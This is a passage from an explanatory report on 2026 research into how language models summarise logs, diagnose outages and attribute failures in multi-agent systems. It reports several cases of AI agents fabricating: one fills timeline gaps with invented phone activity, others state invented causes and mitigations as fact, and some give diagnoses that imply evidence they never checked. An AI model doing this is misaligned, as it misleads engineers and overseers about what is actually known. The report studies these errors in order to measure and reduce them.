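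Without the logs, a judge could also mark down an accurate summary. GPT-5.2 sometimes penalised harmless extra detail. Sonnet 4.6 served as a second judge, partly because it was more lenient and partly to reduce bias towards one model family, since GPT-5.2 had also written the references. On summaries of known quality, Sonnet chose the right label 62% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, so favouritism is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's lead.

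Iakovlev and colleagues did run one check against the logs. A person graded 25 summaries, written by five models about the same five incidents, without knowing which model had written which. The person ranked the models in the same order as the judges, but gave GPT-5.4 an average of 0.95, compared with the judges' 0.63. The person used a shorter and more lenient set of rules, so this gap does not show that the judges were too strict. Five incidents and one grader are also too few to establish how often the summaries contained false details.

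Events are probably harder to reconstruct from real logs. The synthetic logs cover only the part of each system that explains the failure, with little unrelated noise. The simulator also holds activity at a constant rate within each phase, which makes the boundaries between phases sharper than in a failure that builds up slowly. It timestamps every line from a single clock, whereas the clocks on real machines can be out of sync. Engineers also rarely work from logs alone. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, notes that they combine logs with measurements, support tickets and configuration files.

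### Matching each claim to evidence

Finding invented details requires comparing each claim with the record. In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) did this for reports on multi-stage network intrusions, in which an attacker breaks into one machine and then moves on to others. They simulated such attacks on a test network. Their existing detection system turned the recorded activity into structured evidence, including the likely attack stage, suspicious programs and connections, key timestamps and the reason for the chosen defence.

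The reporting system, DeepFaith, first converts this evidence into plain text fields, with the timestamps in order. It then puts those fields into a prompt with an instruction to make no unsupported claims. The prompt also includes the detection system's confidence, so that the model can word uncertain findings cautiously.

Once the model has written a report, a verification step splits it into claims and checks each one for a matching fact in the evidence. The report's faithfulness score is the share of claims with a match, and the model has to rewrite any report that scores below 0.8. In the paper's example, an attacker steals passwords from a workstation and uses them to run commands on a database server. The report on this attack scores 0.83 and passes. Five supported claims out of six would give that score, so a report can pass with an unsupported claim in it.

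Phan and colleagues compared DeepFaith with a fixed template and two simpler uses of the same model, LLaMA-2-13B. The plain version received the evidence with little preparation. The step-by-step version wrote out its reasoning before writing the report.

| Method | Claims without support | Hallucinated events | Report length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 28% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Plain model | 32% | 21.4% | 180 |
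| Step-by-step prompting | 25% | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 8% | 6.1% | 130 |

A hallucinated event is a claim that matches nothing in the evidence. Those percentages come from a separate error analysis of 200 reports, and Phan and colleagues do not say whether they are shares of claims, events or reports. The percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often a statement is false.

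The error analysis had four other categories:

- temporal errors, where an event's time conflicts with the evidence, its position is wrong or its time is missing
- the wrong stage of the attack
- the wrong reason for the defence
- missing critical evidence

Temporal errors fell from 25.8% for the plain model to 11.2% for DeepFaith. They were still more common than hallucinated events, even though the prompt listed the key timestamps in order. The fixed template produced few hallucinated events, but it omitted critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%.

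The paper also reports temporal consistency, the share of reported events whose stated time is among the key timestamps. It was 0.60 for the plain model, 0.68 with step-by-step prompting and 0.88 for DeepFaith. This measure is lenient, because two events could swap times and both would still count as correct.

Phan and colleagues also removed parts of DeepFaith one at a time. Without the timing evidence, temporal consistency dropped from 0.88 to 0.74. Without verification, faithfulness dropped from 0.92 to 0.86, still far above the plain model's 0.68. The verification step uses the same faithfulness score as the evaluation, which gives DeepFaith an advantage by design. But most of the improvement remained without that step, so it came from how the system prepared the evidence and instructed the model.

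DeepFaith's task is also much narrower than the one in SLS-Bench. The detection system has already picked out the relevant events, so the model doesn't have to search a large log. If that system identifies the wrong stage of an attack, a faithful report will repeat the mistake. The error rates for the plain model are dated, since that model, LLaMA-2-13B, came out in 2023.

### Misordered events and invented times

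DeepFaith's temporal category combines misordered events with missing times. Few tests from 2025 and 2026 separate invented times from misordered events, and most of the relevant ones use small or older models. Their results still suggest that the two problems need different remedies.

GPT-4o misordered events in a test by Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025), described in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis*. They recorded a session on a Windows computer in which a user installed a browser and looked up a hacking technique. They then gave GPT-4o about 2,000 entries from the resulting timeline and a program for grouping the entries into larger events, such as a file download. When GPT-4o had to report all the types of event together, it returned the correct events but put those in the middle of the list out of order.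 Every event still had its timestamp, so a program could have sorted them into the correct order.

Sorting does not help when the event is invented. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete copies of an Android phone's memory. The agent filled the gaps with fabricated activities, which made the timeline look complete. A human investigator marked the gaps instead. The comparison is qualitative and gives no error rate, but it shows why a timeline that looks complete can be a bad sign when the record has gaps.

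Models can also make up durations. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long a task they had just finished had taken, without giving them timestamps. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In longer tasks with tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for runs that had lasted ten minutes. Without a clock or timestamps, an agent can't measure elapsed time, so any duration in its closing message is a guess.

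A correct observation can also go out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that 18 models often failed to allow for the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. The study did not examine written reports, but an agent with this weakness could easily describe an hour-old measurement as the current state of a service.

A model may convert even accurate timestamps wrongly. On the night the clocks go back, 01:30 happens twice, so a log entry with only the local time could refer to either of two moments an hour apart. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on clock changes, time zones, the international date line and similar problems. One set had 500 questions in everyday language, including some about putting log times into a common format. Of these 500, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% exactly right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%, and four small open-weight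 models between 10.2% and 28.0%.

Formatting mistakes explain part of the open-weight models' poor results, since only 29% to 57% of their answers had a valid format. They explain much less for GPT-5-nano, which used a valid format 95.6% of the time. At least 22% of its answers had a valid format but were wrong. Its typical problems included times that are skipped when the clocks go forward.

These models had to answer directly in at most 128 tokens, whereas the agents in SLS-Bench could run Python. An agent that uses a time-zone library should make far fewer conversion errors, if it notices that a conversion is needed.

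A model can give a correct answer without using the timestamps. When *Put the World Back* (2026) removed the clock times from questions about basketball games, the stronger models' accuracy barely changed because they could rely on the order of events and a marked row in the data. A model reading an incident log could similarly infer the right sequence from the order of the lines and miss a wrong timestamp. A test that checks only the final sequence would not show that the model had missed it.

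Settling the timeline before a model writes any prose can limit these errors. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating intrusions that orders events strictly by their recorded time and keeps gaps as separate entries. The system sorts events into four types, including data retrieval and denied access. An event that does not clearly fit any type keeps its original name, so an analyst can see that it is unclassified.

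## How often do models name the wrong cause of an outage?

In tests published in 2026, models named the wrong cause in 14% to more than 95% of cases. The best result came from an agent that had good tools for investigating a small demonstration shop. The worst came from older open-weight models diagnosing slowdowns that left few direct clues. When models had only a short summary of a real incident, about three-quarters of their answers were wrong. All of these tests concern failures in ordinary cloud software, not mistakes made by agents.

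Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started a failure, which is difficult because the part of a system that reports an error is often not the part that caused it. Suppose a ticket-booking site is made up of dozens of small programs, called services, that call one another. The site stops taking payments because a database has become read-only. The payment service relies on the order service, which can't save to that database and fills its log with failed attempts. An investigator who looks no further than that log will blame the order service and perhaps restart it, which won't fix the database. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this fault in a test system and describes agents that blamed the services logging database errors instead of the database itself.

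### Older models on a simplified task

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reason about causes when most of the practical obstacles are removed. It used 152 faults from a test system called MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, a demonstration online shop, with exactly one fault in each scenario. The models received a list of alerts, which ordinary software had produced from the raw data, and a map of how the components were connected. The models had to give three candidate causes in order of likelihood, each with a component and a type of fault.

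The researchers tested each of the six models in up to three setups. In the baseline, the model received everything at once and answered in one pass. In the ReAct workflow, it alternated between reasoning and calling a tool, for example to look up a component's neighbours. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, then revised it while carrying it out. The researchers repeated the 300 faults across models, workflows and input formats, and again with one type of data withheld, for a total of 48,000 scenarios and 228 days of running time.

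The table shows how often a model's first choice had both the right component and the right type of fault.

| Model | MicroSS, one pass | MicroSS, ReAct | MicroSS, plan first | Online Boutique, one pass | Online Boutique, ReAct | Online Boutique, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 31% | 29% | 24% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 27% | 27% | 3% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B, distilled) | 26% | – | – | 0.7% | – | – |
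| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 25% | 27% | 23% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 21% | 19% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even the best model was wrong more than two-thirds of the time on MicroSS and almost always on Online Boutique. Giving credit if any of a model's three candidates was correct raised the best scores only to 36% on MicroSS and 9% on Online Boutique. Letting the models investigate step by step did not reliably help, and planning hurt the smallest models badly. With Plan-and-Execute, 87.3% of Qwen 3 (4B)'s runs ended in an execution error.

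More data could also make the answers worse. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts about calls between services, accuracy often improved. With those alerts, the models tended to focus on which service called which and ignore other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones. The study's list of 16 reasoning failures is more useful. GPT-5, as judge, labelled 3,073 runs. It flagged claims with too little evidence in 85% of the ReAct runs, causal links that neither the alerts nor the map supported in 73%, and invented evidence in 44%. A run counted if the problem appeared in any of its three candidates, which pushes these rates up. The judge flagged 15% for blaming the component that had only observed the symptom, as in the payment example.

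The failures that best predicted a wrong answer were not the most frequent ones. A model was at least 45% less likely to answer correctly when it settled too early on one explanation, repeated itself without making progress, picked its evidence arbitrarily or kept a belief that later evidence contradicted.

### Newer models with diagnostic tools

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on more realistic investigations. They created 754 faults of 57 types in two running systems, Online Boutique (11 services) and the ticket-booking system TrainTicket (41 services). Once a fault had visibly taken effect, they saved the system's responses to twelve diagnostic tools, so that every agent could investigate the same incident but choose which logs, settings, alerts or source files to look at. Each agent started with a description of the symptom, had up to 20 steps, and finished by choosing a component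 and a fault type from lists.

The last column of the table shows how often the agent collected all the evidence the researchers considered necessary, whether or not its answer was right.

| Model | Right cause, Online Boutique | Right cause, TrainTicket | Complete evidence, Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 53% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 56% | 64% |
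| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59% | 64% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 26% | 19% |

On average, the models were wrong in 41% of cases on Online Boutique and 51% on TrainTicket. In a separate experiment, GLM-5.1 ran inside the coding tool Codex with up to 50 diagnostic calls and was wrong in 14% of cases on Online Boutique and 33% on TrainTicket. The 14% is the low end of the range.

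Accuracy varies widely by kind of fault, which the averages don't show. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 found the cause of 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. No model found the cause of more than 29% of the hard faults. The easy faults often leave an explicit message, such as a notice that a program failed to download. The hard ones are slowdowns that the researchers injected from outside, so every service can look healthy and the logs contain no record of the injection.

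Differences in the kinds of fault probably also explain part of the gap between the two studies' best first-choice scores on Online Boutique, 3.5% and 78%. Nearly all the faults Riddell and colleagues used there were overloaded processors, memory, disks or networks, while many in the newer test were configuration mistakes. The models and tools also differed, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

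In about 15% of TrainTicket cases, Qwen3.5-Plus identified the right type of fault but named the wrong component. This mistake is easy to make when services share a database or gateway, because one fault can produce errors in several of them. An incident report with this mistake would sound well informed but send the repair to the wrong team.

### Right answers without the evidence

For each fault, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator would need to have seen, and allowed for different ways of finding them. In one Online Boutique case, nothing could reach the shipping service. The rule that directs traffic to it looked for programs labelled "shipping_service", but the program's actual label was "shippingservice". An agent needed to see that the rule matched no running program (M1) and then compare the two labels. It could do so by looking up the rule (M2) and the program's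 label (M3) separately, or by opening a configuration file that contained both (M4):

Complete evidence = M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

The agent established M1 and M2 and correctly reported a label mismatch. But it had never looked at the program's label, so it had seen only one side of the mismatch. Its partial score was (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75, for the first fact and half of the comparison.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each system, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence.

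A strict list of required facts could exaggerate this problem, so the researchers examined 100 such runs from three models by hand. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed while the evidence still fitted more than one fault. In only five did it establish the cause in a valid way that was not on the list.

The agents in this test returned only two labels, so they made no false statements about their investigations. A retrospective has to say more, and it can be unfaithful even when the diagnosis is correct. In one case, an agent correctly attributed a slowdown to an artificial delay in the product catalogue's code. The code contained a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened the code. It had seen that the slowest tenth of requests now took at least four seconds instead of about two milliseconds, and that a search for errors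 found nothing relevant. If a report said "The slowdown came from a delay in the catalogue's code", most readers would assume that someone had found the delay. A faithful report would call the delay the likely explanation and add that nobody had read the code yet.

The missing fact is often the one needed for the repair. Another agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port (a numbered connection point) for its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections, but it never checked which port the database was using, so an engineer reading the report would still have to find the correct one, 3306.

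Guessing from symptoms also worked better in this test than it would in a real investigation, because the agents could choose from a list of possible faults, which an engineer starting a postmortem doesn't have.

A model can collect all the evidence it needs and still name the wrong cause. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases and 18.1% of TrainTicket cases. Checking that a report cites the relevant records would not catch these errors.

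### Causes invented from a summary

Models do worse when they cannot investigate at all. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair and had a model summarize the rest. They then gave eight models each incident's title and summary and asked them to write the cause and the mitigation (the steps that ended the incident) in their own words.

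The researchers checked the answers of three models by hand for 125 incidents, which gave 375 causes and 375 mitigations.

| Result of the hand check | Causes | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 | 8 |
| Correct, but missing details | 90 | 82 |
| Correct overall, but with a factual error | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong: invented facts | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong: faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Wrong: other errors | 103 | 66 |
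| Declined to answer | 16 | 6 |

Across the three models, only 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations were correct, and very few were precise. Each model got 32 to 34 of the 125 causes right. GPT-4.1 got 49 mitigations right, compared with 28 for Qwen3-32B and 20 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. None of the three is a current leading model.

The invented causes were usually plausible. In July 2022, for example, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support requests. A configuration change in a load balancer caused the problem, but the model named "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads", a broad answer that covers most possible causes of an upload failure.

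The model's account of the mitigation was worse. Google's engineers had turned off file attachments and reversed the configuration change. The model wrote that staff had identified the root cause, fixed the upload function, kept users informed and held a review afterwards. That description would fit almost any incident, and it presents these actions as fact although nothing in the summary supports them.

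These errors are unsurprising because many summaries contain no information about the cause. One describes little more than Gmail delivering email late around the world. The cause was again a configuration change, which a model could only have guessed. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well a model would investigate with access to logs, but a better measure of what happens when someone asks for an incident report before anyone has collected the evidence.

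### Why word-overlap scores reward a wrong cause

Researchers often score such answers automatically by comparing their wording with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence, the same quantity that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to compare plans with logs. In its simplest form, it is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in the reference + words in the answer)

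In a simplified version of the file-upload incident, the ten-word reference answer is "File upload failed due to a load balancer configuration change."

| Answer | Words | Shared, in order | Score | Right cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File upload failed due to a database error. | 8 | 6 | 12/18 = 0.67 | no |
| New load balancer settings broke attachments. | 6 | 2 | 4/16 = 0.25 | yes |

The wrong answer about file uploads scores far higher because it repeats the symptom and the sentence pattern. Tran and colleagues found the same thing in their data. Descriptions of causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is what users experienced and B is the fault. The model can copy A from the summary, so its answer gets credit for most of the sentence even if B is wrong.

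Measures that compare meaning instead of exact words have a similar weakness, because two sentences about failed uploads are close in meaning even if the failures had different causes. On one such measure, BERTScore, the causes GPT-4.1 named averaged between 80 and 82 out of 100 for each of the five providers, but the hand check found only 27% of them correct.

Tran and colleagues reported these scores mainly to allow comparison with earlier work. Earlier studies used the same kinds of measure, so their high scores are weak evidence that a model found the right causes. Text scores higher when it sounds like a postmortem, but this also makes a wrong postmortem hard to spot.

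### When the record does not settle the cause

A wrong cause can come from bad reasoning about a good record or from a record that fits several causes. Better models could fix the first problem but not the second. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to separate the two using OpenRCA, a set of 335 labelled faults from the systems of an online market, a bank and a telecoms network. For each question, the agent receives about 2 gigabytes of measurements, logs and records of calls between services, covering a 30-minute window. It has to identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and, to within one minute, the time it began.

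OpenRCA's own agent, running on GPT-5.2, got everything right in 74 of the 335 cases (22%). That is far below the near-maximum diagnosis scores on SLS-Bench's synthetic logs. OpenRCA's standard is also stricter, since an answer with the right cause but the wrong time is not fully correct.

Gopal and Krishnan built their own agent and studied its errors on one of the market's two installations. They gave a second agent the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. They called the error a reasoning gap if the second agent found such a chain and data ambiguity if it didn't. The faulty component had unusual measurements in 69 of the 70 cases, so the record nearly always contained some sign of the fault. The first agent got the reason for the fault wrong more often than the component or the time, and data ambiguity accounted for a larger share of those errors.

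This method probably understates how often the record is ambiguous. An agent that already knows the answer can build a convincing chain from evidence that fits other answers equally well, and the method counts such cases as reasoning gaps. Two engineers who reviewed a sample of 30 judgements mostly agreed with the labels, but they too had seen the answers.

Some errors clearly came from reasoning. The agent's instructions were to prefer the component whose trouble began first. But the windows often contained traces of an earlier fault, because the typical gap between faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the window. The agent often placed the start of the fault at the very edge of the window, where no fault could have begun. On the market's other installation, deleting this instruction raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 24.4% and cut the typical error in the start time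 from 700 seconds to 34. This was a single run on 78 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Knowledge about faults helped more. The researchers used the errors on the first installation to derive rules about which measurements point to which fault. With those rules, the score on the second installation rose from 14.1% to 35.9% on the same evidence. It reached 42.3% when they kept the rules but removed the prescribed step-by-step procedure. Lucky guesses aside, the record therefore held enough evidence to identify the cause in at least two-fifths of these cases. It is unknown how many of the others could be solved from the record.

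Whether a record is sufficient also depends on which parts of the system the investigator can access. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, either an outside load or a defect in the program could overload a processor. Even an agent that reasoned well could not have identified the cause from logs and measurements alone, because it needed the source code to tell the two apart.

### Saying that the cause is unknown

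When the evidence fits several causes, the accurate answer is that the cause is unknown. None of these four tests gives credit for that answer, so a guess can only help a model's score. Riddell and colleagues required three candidates for every fault, and noticed that models often added weakly supported second and third ones to fill the list. Wang and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, Tran and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, and OpenRCA gives zero to an answer with the wrong number of causes.

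In the hand-checked results from real incidents, the models named the correct cause 99 times, named a wrong one 260 times, and declined to name one 16 times. If they had also declined in the 84 cases where they invented facts, their accuracy would still have been 26.4%, but a reader would have received 176 wrong causes instead of 260.

Engineers tend to stop looking once a report names a cause. If a report attributes the failed payments to the order service, they will work on that service and leave the database read-only. If it instead records that the order service could not save data and that nobody has checked the database, they will know to check the database next. An "unknown" entry is most useful when it includes the established facts, the explanations that remain open, and the check that would decide between them.

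A model could also answer "unknown" too often. If it always did so, it would never name a wrong cause, but it would be useless. A fair test would therefore measure both how often a model names a cause and how often it is right when it does, and would include some incidents whose records don't contain enough information to determine the cause.

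## Can models find the step where an agent system went wrong?

The strongest models tested in 2026 usually name the right agent when a team of agents fails a task, but they find the exact step only about a third of the time in long traces and half the time in short ones. Researchers call this problem "failure attribution". Unlike the outages in the previous section, these failures rarely come with an error message. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case as a system that runs without interruption and gives a wrong or unsatisfactory answer.

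### What makes a step decisive

Most studies use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. Several steps can pass this test, so the root cause is the earliest one:

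Root cause = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Here τᵢ is the run after someone corrects step i, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose a museum charges adults $15, or $12 on Sundays. A user asks a team of three agents what two adults would pay this Sunday. The right answer is $24.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step alone rescue the run? |
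|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the adult price without mentioning Sunday | yes |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens last year's price list | no |
| 3 | Planner | Notices the date and asks for this year's list | nothing to correct |
| 4 | Searcher | Reports $15 and leaves out the Sunday price on the next line | yes |
| 5 | Calculator | Doubles $15 and answers $30 | nothing to correct |

Step 2 is a mistake, but the planner caught it, so correcting it would not change the outcome. Steps 1 and 4 are both decisive, and the root cause is the planner's action at step 1. A model that answers "planner, step 3" gets the agent right but the step wrong. Answering "searcher, step 4" earns no credit, even though correcting step 4 would have produced the right answer.

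By this definition, a failed run can also have no root cause. If the calculator had tripled the price instead of doubling it, correcting step 1 would give $36 and correcting step 5 would give $30. No single correction would make the run succeed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* that they have not tested their method on failures that build up from several small errors.

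Under another definition, a different agent can be responsible for the same run's failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. After step 1 the run could still have succeeded, because the searcher might have reported the Sunday price anyway. Failure arguably became inevitable only at step 4, which makes the searcher responsible. By the same reasoning, when one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the fact-checking agent.

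### From Who&When to current results

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 184 failed runs. The Algorithm-Generated subset has 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, with an average of about ten model calls per run. The Hand-Crafted subset has 58 runs of up to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialist agents. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and step in each run and settled their differences by discussion. In 2025 the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

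Results have improved considerably since then. The table combines figures from Wang, Wu and colleagues with those from two later studies, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The methods are given the trace but not the correct answer to the user's question.

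| Method | Hand-Crafted: agent | Hand-Crafted: step | Algorithm-Generated: agent | Algorithm-Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole trace in one prompt (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
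| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The last three rows come from Zheng and colleagues, whose percentages are consistent with samples of 28 and 63 runs, about half of each subset. If those were the sample sizes, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step in Hand-Crafted runs is a single run. The figures are still precise enough to show that a plain prompt to a recent model now does about as well as an elaborate method built on an older one.

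EMFA, the method from Liao and colleagues, runs on GPT-4o and tries to separate the decisive error from its later symptoms. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then follows the same path forward, marking where wrong information entered, changed or was corrected. A separate check looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The process leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run. Without the tracing, accuracy on Hand-Crafted steps fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. EMFA scored lower on three newer open-weight models than on GPT-4o, so the gains from EMFA and from a stronger model may not add together.

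Some methods do better with extra information. FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. When given the correct answer, it found the faulty step in 41.4% of Hand-Crafted runs but only 23.8% of Algorithm-Generated runs. CHIEF, also given the correct answer, found it in 52.0% of Algorithm-Generated runs. FAMAS also used about 432,000 tokens per Hand-Crafted case, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

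Zheng and colleagues suspected that models detect the faulty step more often than they name it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of small open-weight models as they read a trace. For Qwen 7B, the best prompt found 7.1% of the faulty steps in Hand-Crafted traces, and the probe found 28.6%. They also fed the model's internal guess into its output. On Algorithm-Generated traces, this raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy to 30.2%, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

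But the probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled runs and the prompted model did not. It could have picked up general patterns, such as where in a run the labelled errors tend to fall. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training on a small network that takes a step's position into account and does not ask a language model to reason about the trace. The network still beat the language-model methods they tested on Who&When.

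### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

Much of the gap between agent and step accuracy comes from the number of options. A run with five agents may have a hundred steps, so a random guess at the step is far more likely to be wrong. On Hand-Crafted runs, EMFA was about six times as accurate as guessing for agents and eight times as accurate for steps, so its lower accuracy on steps doesn't mean that it extracted less information about them from the trace.

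Agents also have roles, which give a clue that individual steps don't. If a run failed because nobody found the right web page, a reader can reasonably suspect the browsing agent without knowing which of its twenty searches went wrong. People also find it harder to identify the step than the agent. When three experienced developers independently labelled runs for Chen and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

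Errors made early are especially hard to find because their effects appear later. Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's runs into three equal parts. GPT-4o found the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step fell in the first part, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. Magentic-One's failures mostly begin early, with a poor plan or a task sent to the wrong agent, so accuracy is lowest where most of the errors are. The other two systems in the study did not show this pattern.

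Longer traces may make the faulty step harder to find because they contain more steps and usually put more distance between an error and its symptom. EMFA's lower step accuracy on the Hand-Crafted subset is consistent with this, although the two subsets also come from different systems. When Liao and colleagues sorted the Hand-Crafted runs into six groups by length, EMFA's step accuracy held up fairly well in the longest groups. Each group had only nine to eleven runs, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

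Who&When also records what each agent produced but not the full input it received. In the museum example, a reader would need the calculator's input to know whether it had received the word "Sunday" and failed to use it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, agent settings and a description of the system. An agent running on GPT-4o, with the correct answer available, correctly named the agent at fault in 65.9% of these runs and the step where the run went wrong in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and background information, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Full traces therefore improved step accuracy by about 13 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues report as a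 relative improvement of 76%. An organisation that wants useful retrospectives should save what its agents read as well as what they wrote.

### When the answer key is uncertain

Some of the poor results in 2025 were partly due to models miscounting steps. When Ma and colleagues reran the Who&When test with GPT-4o, the model gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the trace in 13.8% of Hand-Crafted runs and 20.6% of Algorithm-Generated ones. Numbering the steps in the prompt and adding the human annotators' instructions raised step accuracy on the Hand-Crafted subset from 6% to 24%. The model had the correct answer to the task with both prompts. Numbering accounted for most of the gain.

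Ma and colleagues then examined the reference labels for 29 Hand-Crafted runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. They gave three reasons, which sometimes overlapped:

- In nine runs, the system had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
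- In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

Experts disagree about which steps are faulty even when they label carefully. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three screened experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. An annotator who expects agents to search the web first may see an error where another sees a reasonable decision to write code. The paper reports that models sampled several times find many of the steps that different experts marked. It concludes that models scored low on earlier benchmarks mostly because they had to give a single answer, not because they lacked ability.

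Ambiguous labels lower the models' scores, but they don't seem to explain all the errors. On the 15 runs whose labels Ma and colleagues considered clear, GPT-4o found the right step only 44% of the time and GPT-5 only 53%. On the 14 uncertain runs, the figures were 24% and 7%. Both samples are small. Accepting several answers also makes it easier for a model to be right.

Labels can also come from models or from planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers all agreed in 766 runs, and two of the three agreed in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. Labeling this way takes less human work, but a new model scored against these labels is partly rewarded for agreeing with older ones. Who&When Pro avoids this problem by planting a single error in a run and replaying it, so the location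 of the error is known. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), it has 12,326 such labels. Planted errors may be easier to identify than the shared and gradual errors that human experts disagree about.

### Changing the step and running it again

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if the step had been different, but most methods don't test this. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, uses the counterfactual definition but has a model estimate the outcome by reading the trace. EMFA does the same in its final stage.

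DoVer, whose name is short for "do-then-verify", makes the change and reruns the system. It works in four stages:

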